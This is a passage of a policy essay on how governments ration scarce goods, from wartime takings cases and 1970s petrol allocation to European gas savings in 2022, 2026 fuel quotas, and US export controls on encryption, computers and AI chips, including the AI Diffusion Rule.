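
The result changes if the customer owns part of the supply. International Paper had a property right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls. At the end of 1917 the government requisitioned the power company's whole output. The water went to generate electricity for war production, and the paper mill stood idle for much of 1918. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) the Court ordered compensation because the government had diverted water the company had a right to use. By this reasoning, a business that subscribes to an AI model looks more like Omnia. A company that owns servers inside a data centre would have a better claim, although courts now apply further tests.

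The government may also cut off a distributor that breaks ration rules. Steuart, a fuel oil dealer in Washington, had delivered many thousands of gallons without collecting coupons, and the Office of Price Administration barred it from receiving oil for resale for most of a year. The dealer argued that Congress had never authorised such a punishment. In *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944) the Court held that the power to allocate a scarce good includes the power to withhold it from a dealer who distributes it unfairly. It distinguished orders meant only to punish, with no bearing on distribution.

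*Yakus v. United States* (1944) upheld both Congress's grant of price-setting power to an official and its limits on legal challenges to his rules. Albert Yakus, a meat dealer, had sold beef above the legal price. Congress had told the Price Administrator to set prices that were "generally fair and equitable" and that served the law's stated aims, such as preventing inflation. The Court found these instructions precise enough for judges to check whether the Administrator had followed them. It also accepted strict limits on review. A seller had 60 days to protest against a price rule and could then appeal to a special court, but could not wait until a criminal trial to argue that the rule was invalid. Two of the three dissenters objected that a court should not have to convict someone under a rule whose validity it may not examine.

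Physical control matters more than the size of the loss in deciding whether the government owes compensation. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a national strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Court treated this as a taking and awarded one company $2,241.26, its operating loss from a wage increase the government had ordered. The War Production Board had ordered gold mines to close in 1942, hoping that their miners would move to copper mines. The gold mines stayed shut for more than two years, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court awarded the owners nothing because the government had never occupied or used the mines. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought the order had, in effect, temporarily taken them. The distinction seems artificial from the owner's side, and it gives a government a financial reason to order a business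 to stop rather than run it.

Congress had authorised all these measures except the seizure of the coal mines, which President Roosevelt ordered on his own wartime authority before Congress passed a law on such seizures. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). No law authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. The Defense Production Act did let the President requisition some property, but his lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome and slow.

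### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded South Korea. The armed forces needed equipment quickly, and Truman wanted to stop hoarding and give defence orders first claim on steel, aluminium and copper. According to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (2025), Truman presented the law as a continuation of the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Officials revived the Controlled Materials Plan in 1951.

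The Act had seven parts, or titles. Title I let the President put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title II covered requisitioning, and Title III authorised loans and purchases to help industry expand. Titles IV, V and VI dealt with prices and wages, labour disputes, and consumer and property credit. Title VII contained definitions and general provisions. The government used the Act to build capacity as well as to divide supplies, and American aluminium production roughly doubled between 1950 and 1954.

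Congress let the Defense Production Act's powers over prices, wages and labour disputes lapse on 30 April 1953, and its powers over requisitioning and credit on 30 June, according to Levin's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025). It kept Titles I, III and VII, so the President could still direct and expand supply under the Act but could no longer use it to seize property or hold down prices. The eCFR, the online collection of federal regulations, still lists allotments as a type of allocation order, together with orders to reserve capacity and orders to stop or divert production.

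## Fuel, gas and electricity emergencies, 1973 to 2026

In 1970 Congress gave the President the power to control prices, and in August 1971 Nixon used it to freeze American wages and prices. Controls on many prices ended after 90 days, but those on oil remained. In October 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on the United States, and by January 1974 the price of oil had tripled. The price ceiling kept American petrol cheap, so drivers wanted more of it than refiners could supply.

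### American petrol by past purchases

Congress responded in November 1973 with the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, *Public Law 93-159* (1973). It gave the President 15 days to issue rules on who would get crude oil and refined fuels, and at what price. As far as practicable, each independent dealer and small refiner was to receive at least as much as in the same period of 1972, or proportionally less if national supply had fallen. Petrol stations could pass on cost increases dollar for dollar. The Act listed nine aims, including public health, farming, competition and "economic efficiency", without ranking them.

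The rule of allocating fuel according to past purchases appealed to Congress partly because the big oil companies were dropping independent dealers. Senator Walter Mondale testified in 1973 that more than 150 independent stations had closed in Minnesota. The rule also spared officials from judging how much petrol each of thousands of businesses deserved.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Draft Regulatory Analysis* (1980) explains how the system worked from January 1974. Each month a supplier estimated its deliveries. It reserved 3% (5% from 1979) for state governments to distribute in hardship cases, and met the full current needs of farmers and the armed forces. It then divided what remained by the total it owed its other customers. This allocation fraction usually had to be the same for all those customers nationwide.

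Suppose a supplier expects to deliver 1,000,000 gallons. It reserves 50,000 for the states and sends 50,000 to farmers and the armed forces. Its other customers are entitled to 1,200,000 gallons, but only 900,000 remain, so the fraction of its entitlement each customer receives is 0.75. A station that bought 40,000 gallons in the same month of 1972 gets 30,000.

Police, bus companies, hauliers and energy producers formed a middle group, which received the same fraction of its current needs instead of its past purchases. Only the suppliers checked what these customers and the farmers said they needed. The department concluded that the rule encouraged exaggeration and gave priority users no reason to save fuel. In August 1979 it limited priority users to their past purchases too, though they still received that amount in full. Past purchases were easier to check, but a farmer who had since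 planted more land could no longer claim the extra fuel automatically.

### Fuel in the wrong places

The rules still used 1972 as the base year in early 1979, although towns had grown and stations had closed since then. Wholesalers still received petrol for some stations that no longer existed. Suppliers had to keep offering petrol to their old customers, who could buy elsewhere without losing their entitlement. In March 1980 the oil company Cities Service offered its customers 75% of their base amounts, and they left 7% of its supply unbought.

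A shortage also changes where people drive. In 1979, motorists worried about finding petrol gave up trips to the country and filled up near home. Rural and holiday areas were still entitled to petrol for visitors who no longer came, while drivers in some cities queued. The Department of Energy had the power to move petrol between regions. *Effects in Washington, D.C., Area of 1979 Gasoline Shortage*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that neither the department nor the oil companies used their powers to help the capital. The department later estimated that collecting the information for such transfers would take several months, by which time a shortage like the one in 1979 would be over.

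Officials moved the base period forward twice in spring 1979. They also let a buyer claim a higher base if it had bought at least 10% more, on average, between October 1978 and February 1979. The second change was meant to help growing businesses, but it compared winter purchases with those in other seasons. Four New England states with ski areas or on the way to them gained more than 8% in summer entitlements, although they were growing more slowly than the country as a whole. The department based these estimates on data from eight large suppliers and warned that they were not conclusive.

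Priority lists left out some industries that priority users depended on. Oil production had priority, for example, but at first the plastics industry, which made pipes for oil wells, did not. It could not get enough propane to make the pipes, and the shortage of pipes disrupted oil production.

Giving some users priority also meant deeper cuts for the rest. *The U.S. Petroleum Crisis of 1979* (Verleger, 1979) reports that petrol supply in the second quarter of 1979 was 6% lower than a year earlier, but service stations received only 80 to 90% of their 1978 amounts. Refiners had to supply farmers and emergency services in full first, and were also building up stocks.

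The price rules made it profitable for refiners to delay selling petrol. A refiner could add one month's rise in crude oil costs to the price of everything it sold the next month, including petrol made earlier from cheaper oil. Verleger calculates that waiting was profitable if costs rose by more than about 0.5 to 0.7 cents a gallon a month. They rose by 2.0 cents in April, 2.1 in May and 3.8 in June. The government was also urging refiners to build stocks at the time. Verleger estimates that the shortfall in all oil products was about 900,000 barrels a day, and that it would have been 323,000 if refiners had managed their stocks as they did in 1978.

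Other economists who discussed the paper mostly agreed that the allocation system had made the petrol shortage worse, but several defended the larger stocks. Arthur Okun thought it prudent to save oil when nobody knew how much would arrive later in the year. Robert Lawrence pointed out that stocks were low in March, so refiners would probably have rebuilt them without encouragement.

### What the queues cost

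A low official price saves drivers money, but the time they spend queuing may offset the saving. *Value of Time* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2024) describes a natural experiment from spring 1980 studied by Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie. Price controls let some motorists choose between queuing for cheap petrol and paying more elsewhere without a wait. Their choices implied that they valued an hour of queuing at roughly their hourly pay after tax.

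Drivers also bought more at each visit so that they could queue less often. *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1989) estimated that for every dollar price controls saved drivers, they lost time and trouble worth $1.16 on average, through both the waiting and the larger purchases. A retired driver with time to spare may well have come out ahead.

Frech and Lee (1987), in *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets*, studied the distribution of petrol between cities and the countryside during the 1973–74 and 1979 crises. In California, city drivers waited longer than rural drivers for petrol at a similar price. Moving some petrol from the countryside to the cities would therefore have reduced the total cost of waiting.

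The most recent estimate comes from *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026), which uses an American Automobile Association survey of petrol stations from February 1974, when the United States had about 9% less petrol than usual. Of the stations surveyed, 10.1% had run out, 27.6% were limiting purchases and 62.3% were operating normally. More than 90% of stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting sales, but none were in Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii or Wyoming.

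Albrecht and colleagues estimate that stations operating normally sold about 106% of their usual amount, because petrol was cheap, while the others sold about 66%. They estimate that if the same petrol had been divided so that the last gallon was worth the same to drivers everywhere, the shortage would have cost drivers the equivalent of about 2% of their usual spending on petrol. Sending it to the wrong places cost them a further 2.2 to 17.7%.

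The range is wide because nobody knows how much drivers at an empty station would have paid. The survey also recorded only whether a station was short of petrol, so the sales figures were calculated using assumptions about price and demand.

Albrecht and colleagues blame the price ceiling. If petrol sells for the same price everywhere, a supplier has no reason to send it where drivers need it most, and will choose the places that are cheapest to reach. This is plausible, but by February 1974 suppliers also had to follow allocation rules about whom to serve, and the survey cannot separate the two causes. The New England Fuel Institute told officials in 1974 that the worst confusion had come earlier, when there were price controls but no compulsory allocation. It warned against ending allocation while the price controls remained.

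The Federal Energy Administration, which ran the programme at the time, defended it in its *Enrolled Bill Report on H.R. 16757*. The agency said that the programme had prevented massive disruption to the economy and that the uses Congress put first had enough fuel. The studies of queues do not contradict the second claim, because they measure the burden on ordinary motorists. They do suggest that supplying the priority uses placed a heavy burden on those motorists.

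### Unused coupons and the end of controls

The allocation system divided petrol among businesses and left drivers to queue for it. The government also prepared to ration petrol to drivers directly. Time described a plan that would let each of about 120 million licensed drivers over 18 buy coupons for 32 to 35 gallons a month, with less for people who lived near good public transport. Each state would hold back 3% of the coupons for hardship cases, and some 5,000 local boards would help run the scheme. The scheme was expected to cost $1.4 billion a year.

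The government printed 4.8 billion ration coupons in 1974 and never issued them. Nine years later they were still under guard at an army depot in Pueblo, Colorado, according to *Coupon Caper*, a column in Reason by the economist Murray Rothbard, who opposed all rationing. The paper was rotting and several million coupons were missing. Officials could not simply throw the rest away, because their portrait of George Washington was so like the one on the dollar bill that change machines accepted them.

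In January 1975 the Ford administration warned that rationing would take four to six months to start and need 15,000 to 25,000 full-time federal staff. The House of Representatives rejected President Carter's rationing plan in May 1979. Congress let a revised version stand in 1980, but according to the plan's text, as reposted by Energy Skeptic, the President could use it only if supplies of petrol and similar fuels were likely to fall at least 20% short for 30 days or more. The shortages of 1974 and 1979 were both much smaller. GAO's *Gasoline Allocation* (1980) noted that allocation by past purchases was the only programme available for shortfalls under 20%.

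The 1973 Act was due to expire in February 1975, but Congress extended it, first for six months and later until September 1981. By 1975 the embargo was over and supplies were close to normal, but imported oil was expensive, and Congress feared that lifting the controls suddenly would harm the economy. President Reagan ended the controls by executive order on 28 January 1981. *After the EPAA* (1981) reports that a few measures continued for some weeks, including the states' reserve of heating oil and diesel and priority for public transport.

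A measure for an acute shortage had therefore lasted more than seven years. According to the Department of Energy's analysis, the rules guaranteed supplies to existing businesses, including inefficient ones, and made it harder for better competitors to grow. Some stations might have closed without them. This protection may be one reason such rules are hard to remove.

### Britain's three-day week

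Britain rationed electricity by limiting when it could be used. Most of its power came from coal, and in November 1973 the miners banned overtime in a dispute over pay. The government declared a state of emergency under the Emergency Powers Act 1920. In December Parliament passed the Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973, which let ministers regulate the supply and use of fuels and electricity by order.

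From 1 January 1974 most businesses could use electricity on only three specified days a week, and could not work longer hours on those days. Hospitals, food shops and newspaper presses were exempt. Factories with processes that had to run continuously, such as furnaces, could operate all week on 65% of their normal electricity. Television stations had to stop broadcasting at 10.30 pm.

The rule was easy to enforce because a factory lit on the wrong day was visible from the street. It also required almost no information about individual firms, except for furnaces and similar plants, where someone had to establish normal use. But it treated firms that could easily move their work to other days the same as firms that could not.

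Firms lost two of their usual five working days, but gross domestic product was only 2 to 3% lower in the first quarter of 1974 than in the previous quarter. Businesses worked faster, ran their own generators, used natural light and sold from stock. The GDP figure understates the restrictions' effect because it includes exempt activities and the weeks after the restrictions ended. Firms also could not have kept selling from stock indefinitely.

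The miners began a full strike in February, and the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost it. The new government settled the dispute, and the three-day week ended on 7 March, after just over nine weeks. Ending it was simpler than ending the American controls because no business stood to gain from keeping the restrictions once coal was moving again.

### Europe's gas in 2022

Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe in stages after invading Ukraine in February 2022. In August the EU's member governments adopted Council Regulation 2022/1369, which asked each country to use 15% less gas between August 2022 and March 2023 than its average for those months over the previous five years. Each government chose its own methods. The Council never used its power to make the target compulsory in a severe shortage, with exceptions for countries such as those poorly connected to the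 European gas network.

The United States had adopted a similar formula in 1979. The U.S. Code's *Emergency Energy Conservation* chapter defines each state's target as its past use minus a uniform national percentage. This is less rigid than a past-use quota for each petrol station, because a state can cut deeply in one place and not at all in another.

An EU regulation from 2017 already determined who would lose gas last if voluntary savings failed. It protected households and let governments add essential social services, some small businesses and heating plants that served homes. Large industrial users would therefore have faced the first compulsory cuts. Germany's network regulator prepared to choose among them but never had to, because the government did not declare the highest level of emergency.

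EU gas use fell by 17.7% over the eight months, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. This beat the target, but the figure is not adjusted for weather, and the winter was mild. Gas prices had also briefly exceeded €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than ten times their usual level before the crisis.

*Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis* (Oliver Ruhnau and colleagues, 2023) uses past data to estimate how much gas homes, factories and power stations would normally have burned at the temperatures that occurred. Actual use in the second half of 2022 was 23% lower than this estimate, so mild weather cannot explain the German savings.

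Industry began to save gas in September 2021, when prices were already rising and almost a year before the EU set its 15% target, so price must have driven at least those early cuts. Small users, mainly households, began to save substantially in March 2022, soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Many still had contracts at old prices, so public appeals and worry about future bills or the war probably played a part. The target's own effect is unclear because the EU set it when prices were near their peak and every government was already urging people to save.

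Germany also used past consumption to set gas subsidies, without limiting how much anyone could buy. From January 2023 it subsidised 80% of a household's expected annual use, as estimated in September 2022, bringing the price of that share down to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Large industrial users got a lower price on 70% of their 2021 consumption. A household that turned down its heating kept the same payment because the subsidy was based on past use.

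A household with an expected use of 20,000 kilowatt-hours and a contract price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour receives 8 cents on 16,000 kilowatt-hours, or €1,280. If it uses the full 20,000, it pays €4,000 less €1,280, or €2,720. If it cuts its use to 15,000, it pays €3,000 less €1,280, or €1,720, so it saves €1,000, the full 20 cents for each kilowatt-hour it did not use. If the state had instead capped the price of all its gas at 12 cents, the same cut would have saved only €600.

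The German scheme still favoured people who had used a lot of gas, so the owner of a large, draughty house received more money than a careful tenant. But this affected only how the money was distributed, because anyone who needed more gas could buy it at the full price, which the American petrol rules had not allowed. The scheme was very expensive for the state and depended on there being enough gas to buy. It ended in December 2023.

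### Fuel rationing in 2026

A war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and liquefied natural gas. Oil supply fell by more than 10 million barrels a day in March, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) co-ordinated the release of 400 million barrels from emergency stocks and confirmed that some countries rationed fuel to reduce demand.

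Most governments tried other measures as well. *Iran war analysis* (Gabbatiss, 2026) counted nearly 200 policies in at least 60 countries by early April, and Winston (2026) quoted an IEA official who put the total at more than 115 countries by August. These policies included working from home, subsidies and lower speed limits, so the count does not show how many countries rationed fuel.

India's scheme shows how a price ceiling can lead to a quota. State-owned companies held down the price of diesel at filling stations, and by June they were losing about 5 billion rupees a day on petrol, diesel and cooking gas. Diesel cost 95.20 rupees a litre at the pump in Delhi but 134.50 in bulk, according to The Hitavada's *Centre limits diesel sales to 200 litres per vehicle in a day* (2026). Factories and other large users began buying at filling stations. In May, diesel sales at state companies' stations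 were more than 10% higher than a year earlier in 327 districts, and more than 30% higher in 80 of them.

Asia Bulletin's *Government notifies control order to curb black marketing, hoarding of diesel* (2026) reports that in June the government limited each customer or vehicle to 200 litres of diesel a day for up to 90 days. The government also barred industrial and commercial bulk users from filling stations and banned resale. Oil companies and station owners had to enforce the rules, and staff could pump diesel only into vehicle tanks or approved containers.

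The limit was far above what a private car could hold, so most drivers would not notice it. But someone who bought 200 litres and resold them at the bulk price could make up to 7,860 rupees a day, a strong reason to evade the ban. The sales figures come from the month before the order, so they show why the government acted but not whether the order worked.

Sri Lanka controlled ordinary drivers more closely. It rationed fuel with QR codes, which let stations check a customer's ration electronically, and had used a similar system in its 2022 economic crisis. On 25 August 2026 a government spokesman said that diesel use had fallen by 10% and petrol use by 9% since the system began, and that essential sectors were getting fuel first, according to Daily FT's *QR fuel distribution to continue* (2026). He called the reduction relatively limited. Some of it may have come from higher prices or weaker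 business activity. The government kept the system and gave no end date, saying only that the oil crisis was not over.

In October President Trump said he would use the Defense Production Act to spend $150 million on increasing US petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

### Past use as a basis for AI quotas

AI providers' usage records would make it easy to set quotas based on past use, but the records would go out of date much faster than those for petrol. If a government divided inference capacity according to use a year earlier, and capacity had since grown 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI estimates, each customer would be entitled to 3.4 times its old use. A company whose needs had not changed would get more than three times what it could use, while one whose needs had grown tenfold would get about a third of what it wanted. A company founded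 since then would get nothing without a special rule.

Letting customers sell unused shares would correct much of this, but it would also give established users a windfall. The German method would avoid the problem by giving hospitals or universities a fixed sum based on past use and letting them buy AI services at the market price.

Exemptions would need as much care as they did in the oil crisis. Giving a hospital priority would do little good if the software company that connects its records to an AI model did not have priority too.

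Congress could keep extending the expiry date of the American petrol controls, so the date did not end them. A law on AI capacity could also require officials to relax quotas when customers regularly leave part of their entitlement unused, as Cities Service's customers did in 1980. Unused entitlements can mean that the shortage is over or that the quota went to the wrong customers, and either would be a reason to change it.

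## Controls on encryption, computers and AI chips, 1990s to 2026

Export controls limit sales of goods because of what a foreign buyer might do with them, rather than because the goods are scarce, which was why governments rationed fuel and steel. A seller needs a government licence to send a listed item to certain countries or customers, and officials can refuse to grant one. The United States has used this power to decide who abroad may have strong encryption, fast computers and, since 2022, AI chips.

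### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department kept strong encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export ordinary programs whose keys had no more than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on about 250 computers.

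US export rules treated encryption programs on paper and on disk differently. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which includes printed encryption programs. It did not let him export a disk containing the same programs, although anyone abroad could have typed them in from the book.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, with no firm deadline for a final decision and no review by a court.

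That September the appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the larger panel never ruled, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003. The 1999 opinion therefore binds no court, although people often cite it as if it had settled the question.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000), from a different appeals court, still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot. But code also makes a computer do something, and the court said the government may regulate that function if it has a substantial interest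 and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court because of the new rules, without deciding whether the encryption controls met this test.

Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to most countries after a technical review, and programmers could post source code if they notified the government. By then foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, and online shopping depended on it. Neither case dealt with model weights, which people can't read the way programmers read source code.

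### Speed limits for computers

Officials limited computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, the limit depended on the destination. Close allies could buy almost anything. A second group, including South Korea and most of Latin America, could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a licence. For a third group, including China, India and Russia, the limit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. A fourth group, including Iran and North Korea, could buy practically nothing.

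The limit for military buyers in the third group rose to 6,500 in 1999, 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. By then it had increased 95-fold in six years, doubling about every 11 months.

The government kept raising the limits because ordinary computers kept reaching them. When Apple released the Power Mac G4 in August 1999, the faster versions exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, the level above which a 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling to countries in the third group. The President had to wait 180 days to change that level. Buyers could also link many permitted machines into a faster one. GAO criticized the White House for basing the increases on what was already on sale, without properly studying what foreign armed forces could do with the extra speed.

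### AI chips from October 2022

The United States introduced export controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export licensing, later said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

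The threshold uses a score now called total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives almost the same score.

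The 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 on its measure of computing performance and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and an exchange rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second.

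In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection-speed test and set lower limits for chips that packed a lot of computing into a small area. To stop resale to China, it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries. It also extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

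The H20 had 15% of the H100's score, but its faster memory made it good at running models for users, where memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The government had designed the threshold with training in mind. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 with an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. It allowed sales to resume that summer.

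### Smuggling and substitutes

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The scale of the smuggling is highly uncertain, but criminal cases show that it happens. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026) describes a case, made public by prosecutors on 8 December 2025, that involved $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. On the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China legally.

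In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, and Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* says that the ban on powerful chips did not prevent R1. Since the H800 was allowed under the original rules, R1 is better evidence that the first threshold was badly placed than that a stricter one would fail.

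China also has its own chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that the White House adviser David Sacks said in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the H200. A rejection would not prove that Huawei has caught up with Nvidia, because a government might turn down better foreign chips to guarantee its own manufacturers a market.

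In May 2026, Kimi K2.6, a model from a Beijing company, trailed OpenAI by about nine months. This fits the view that the controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. But American companies also had more money and an earlier start, and nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, the clearest quota scheme yet for AI, required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and divided countries into three tiers.

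The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips without limit. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo made up the bottom tier and could expect to be refused. The middle tier was everyone else, about 150 countries by an estimate quoted in Reason, including India, Brazil, Poland, Israel and Switzerland. Each middle-tier country had a quota measured in TPP.

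Dividing by 15,824 converts the limits into H100 chips.

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases by one buyer in a year, with no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after a security agreement with the United States | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one middle-tier country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

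Exempt sales could exceed a country's quota. Small purchases did not count against the quota, and neither did chips sold to approved companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company that uses up its host country's allocation until the bureau approves the company, which then has its own allocation. To be approved, the company had to meet strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff.

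Companies based in the top tier could apply for a single approval covering all their data centres outside the bottom tier. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's whole basic quota. Much of the middle tier's access would have come through American companies.

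The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time. Exporting the weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in top-tier countries. Published weights were exempt. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a free-market research group, told Reason in 2025 that every existing model was below the threshold.

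The country quota would have let a country train a model that reached the weights threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a country that put its full quota of 50,000 chips in one place could have reached the threshold in about 58 days. The quota would still have limited how many such models the country could train and serve.

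### Why the government withdrew it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025). The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule only on 19 November 2026 and stated that it "has never been enforced", so there is no record of how the quotas would have worked.

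The best argument for country quotas is that limiting a country's chip imports also limits how many chips can be smuggled out of it. Officials cannot follow every chip after it leaves the factory. If the median estimate for 2024 is right, smugglers took nearly as many chips into China that year as the quotas would let three countries import in three years. The quotas also gave governments and companies a reason to accept American security standards, because doing so let them get more chips. The bureau argued that a three-year plan would make the rules predictable and slow the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters.

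Chipmakers objected that customers who could not get enough American chips would buy someone else's. Mittelsteadt argued that lost sales would also leave American companies with less to spend on research. The chipmakers' objection was weaker in 2025 than it may become, because Huawei could not make enough chips to supply the rest of the world. But customers that build their data centres and software around another supplier's chips may not return to American ones.

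States excluded from the top tier objected to their tier as well as to the size of the quotas. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The quotas were also equal regardless of population, so Iceland would have been allowed one H100 for every eight people and India one for every 29,000.

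The country quotas would also have gone out of date, as the MTOPS limits did, and the bureau had announced no figures for later years.

### The controls in late 2026

The Trump administration has replaced country quotas with licences that depend on the destination, the chip and the customer.

| Destination or customer | Rule for advanced AI chips in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China and Macau, chips up to the level of the H200 | Licence, with each application judged on its merits |
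| China and Macau, faster chips | Licence, normally refused |
| Other countries under an arms embargo | Licence, normally refused |
| Companies based in any of these places, buying for use elsewhere | Licence, normally refused |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, except for American companies if the seller reports the sale |
| Other countries in the 2023 rules, such as Saudi Arabia | Licence |
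| Data centres anywhere that rent a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or embargoed countries | Licence, with each application judged on its merits |

The first line of the table comes from a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, so it also limits the memory speed that made the H20 useful. Each shipment must leave from the United States after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample.

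It also caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send 200,000 to China. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so that would be four times the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule set for Switzerland. A limit tied to American sales needs no revision as the industry grows, but it also lets China's supply grow along with America's.

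At the same time, President Trump set a 25% duty on imports of similar chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers must enter the United States for testing, so the government can collect money on the sales.

The November 2026 rule dealt with the rental of computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country. The government had already used export controls in June 2026 to restrict access to two running Anthropic models.

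Sellers now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or an embargoed country. That is about 758 H100s. At 40% of top speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is high enough for everyday business use but too low for training a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

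Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running models for customers.

The same rule removed the control on model weights. It added the five countries in the table because of what the bureau called a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". House Democrats were meanwhile seeking records of an investigation into chip diversion involving Nvidia and Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

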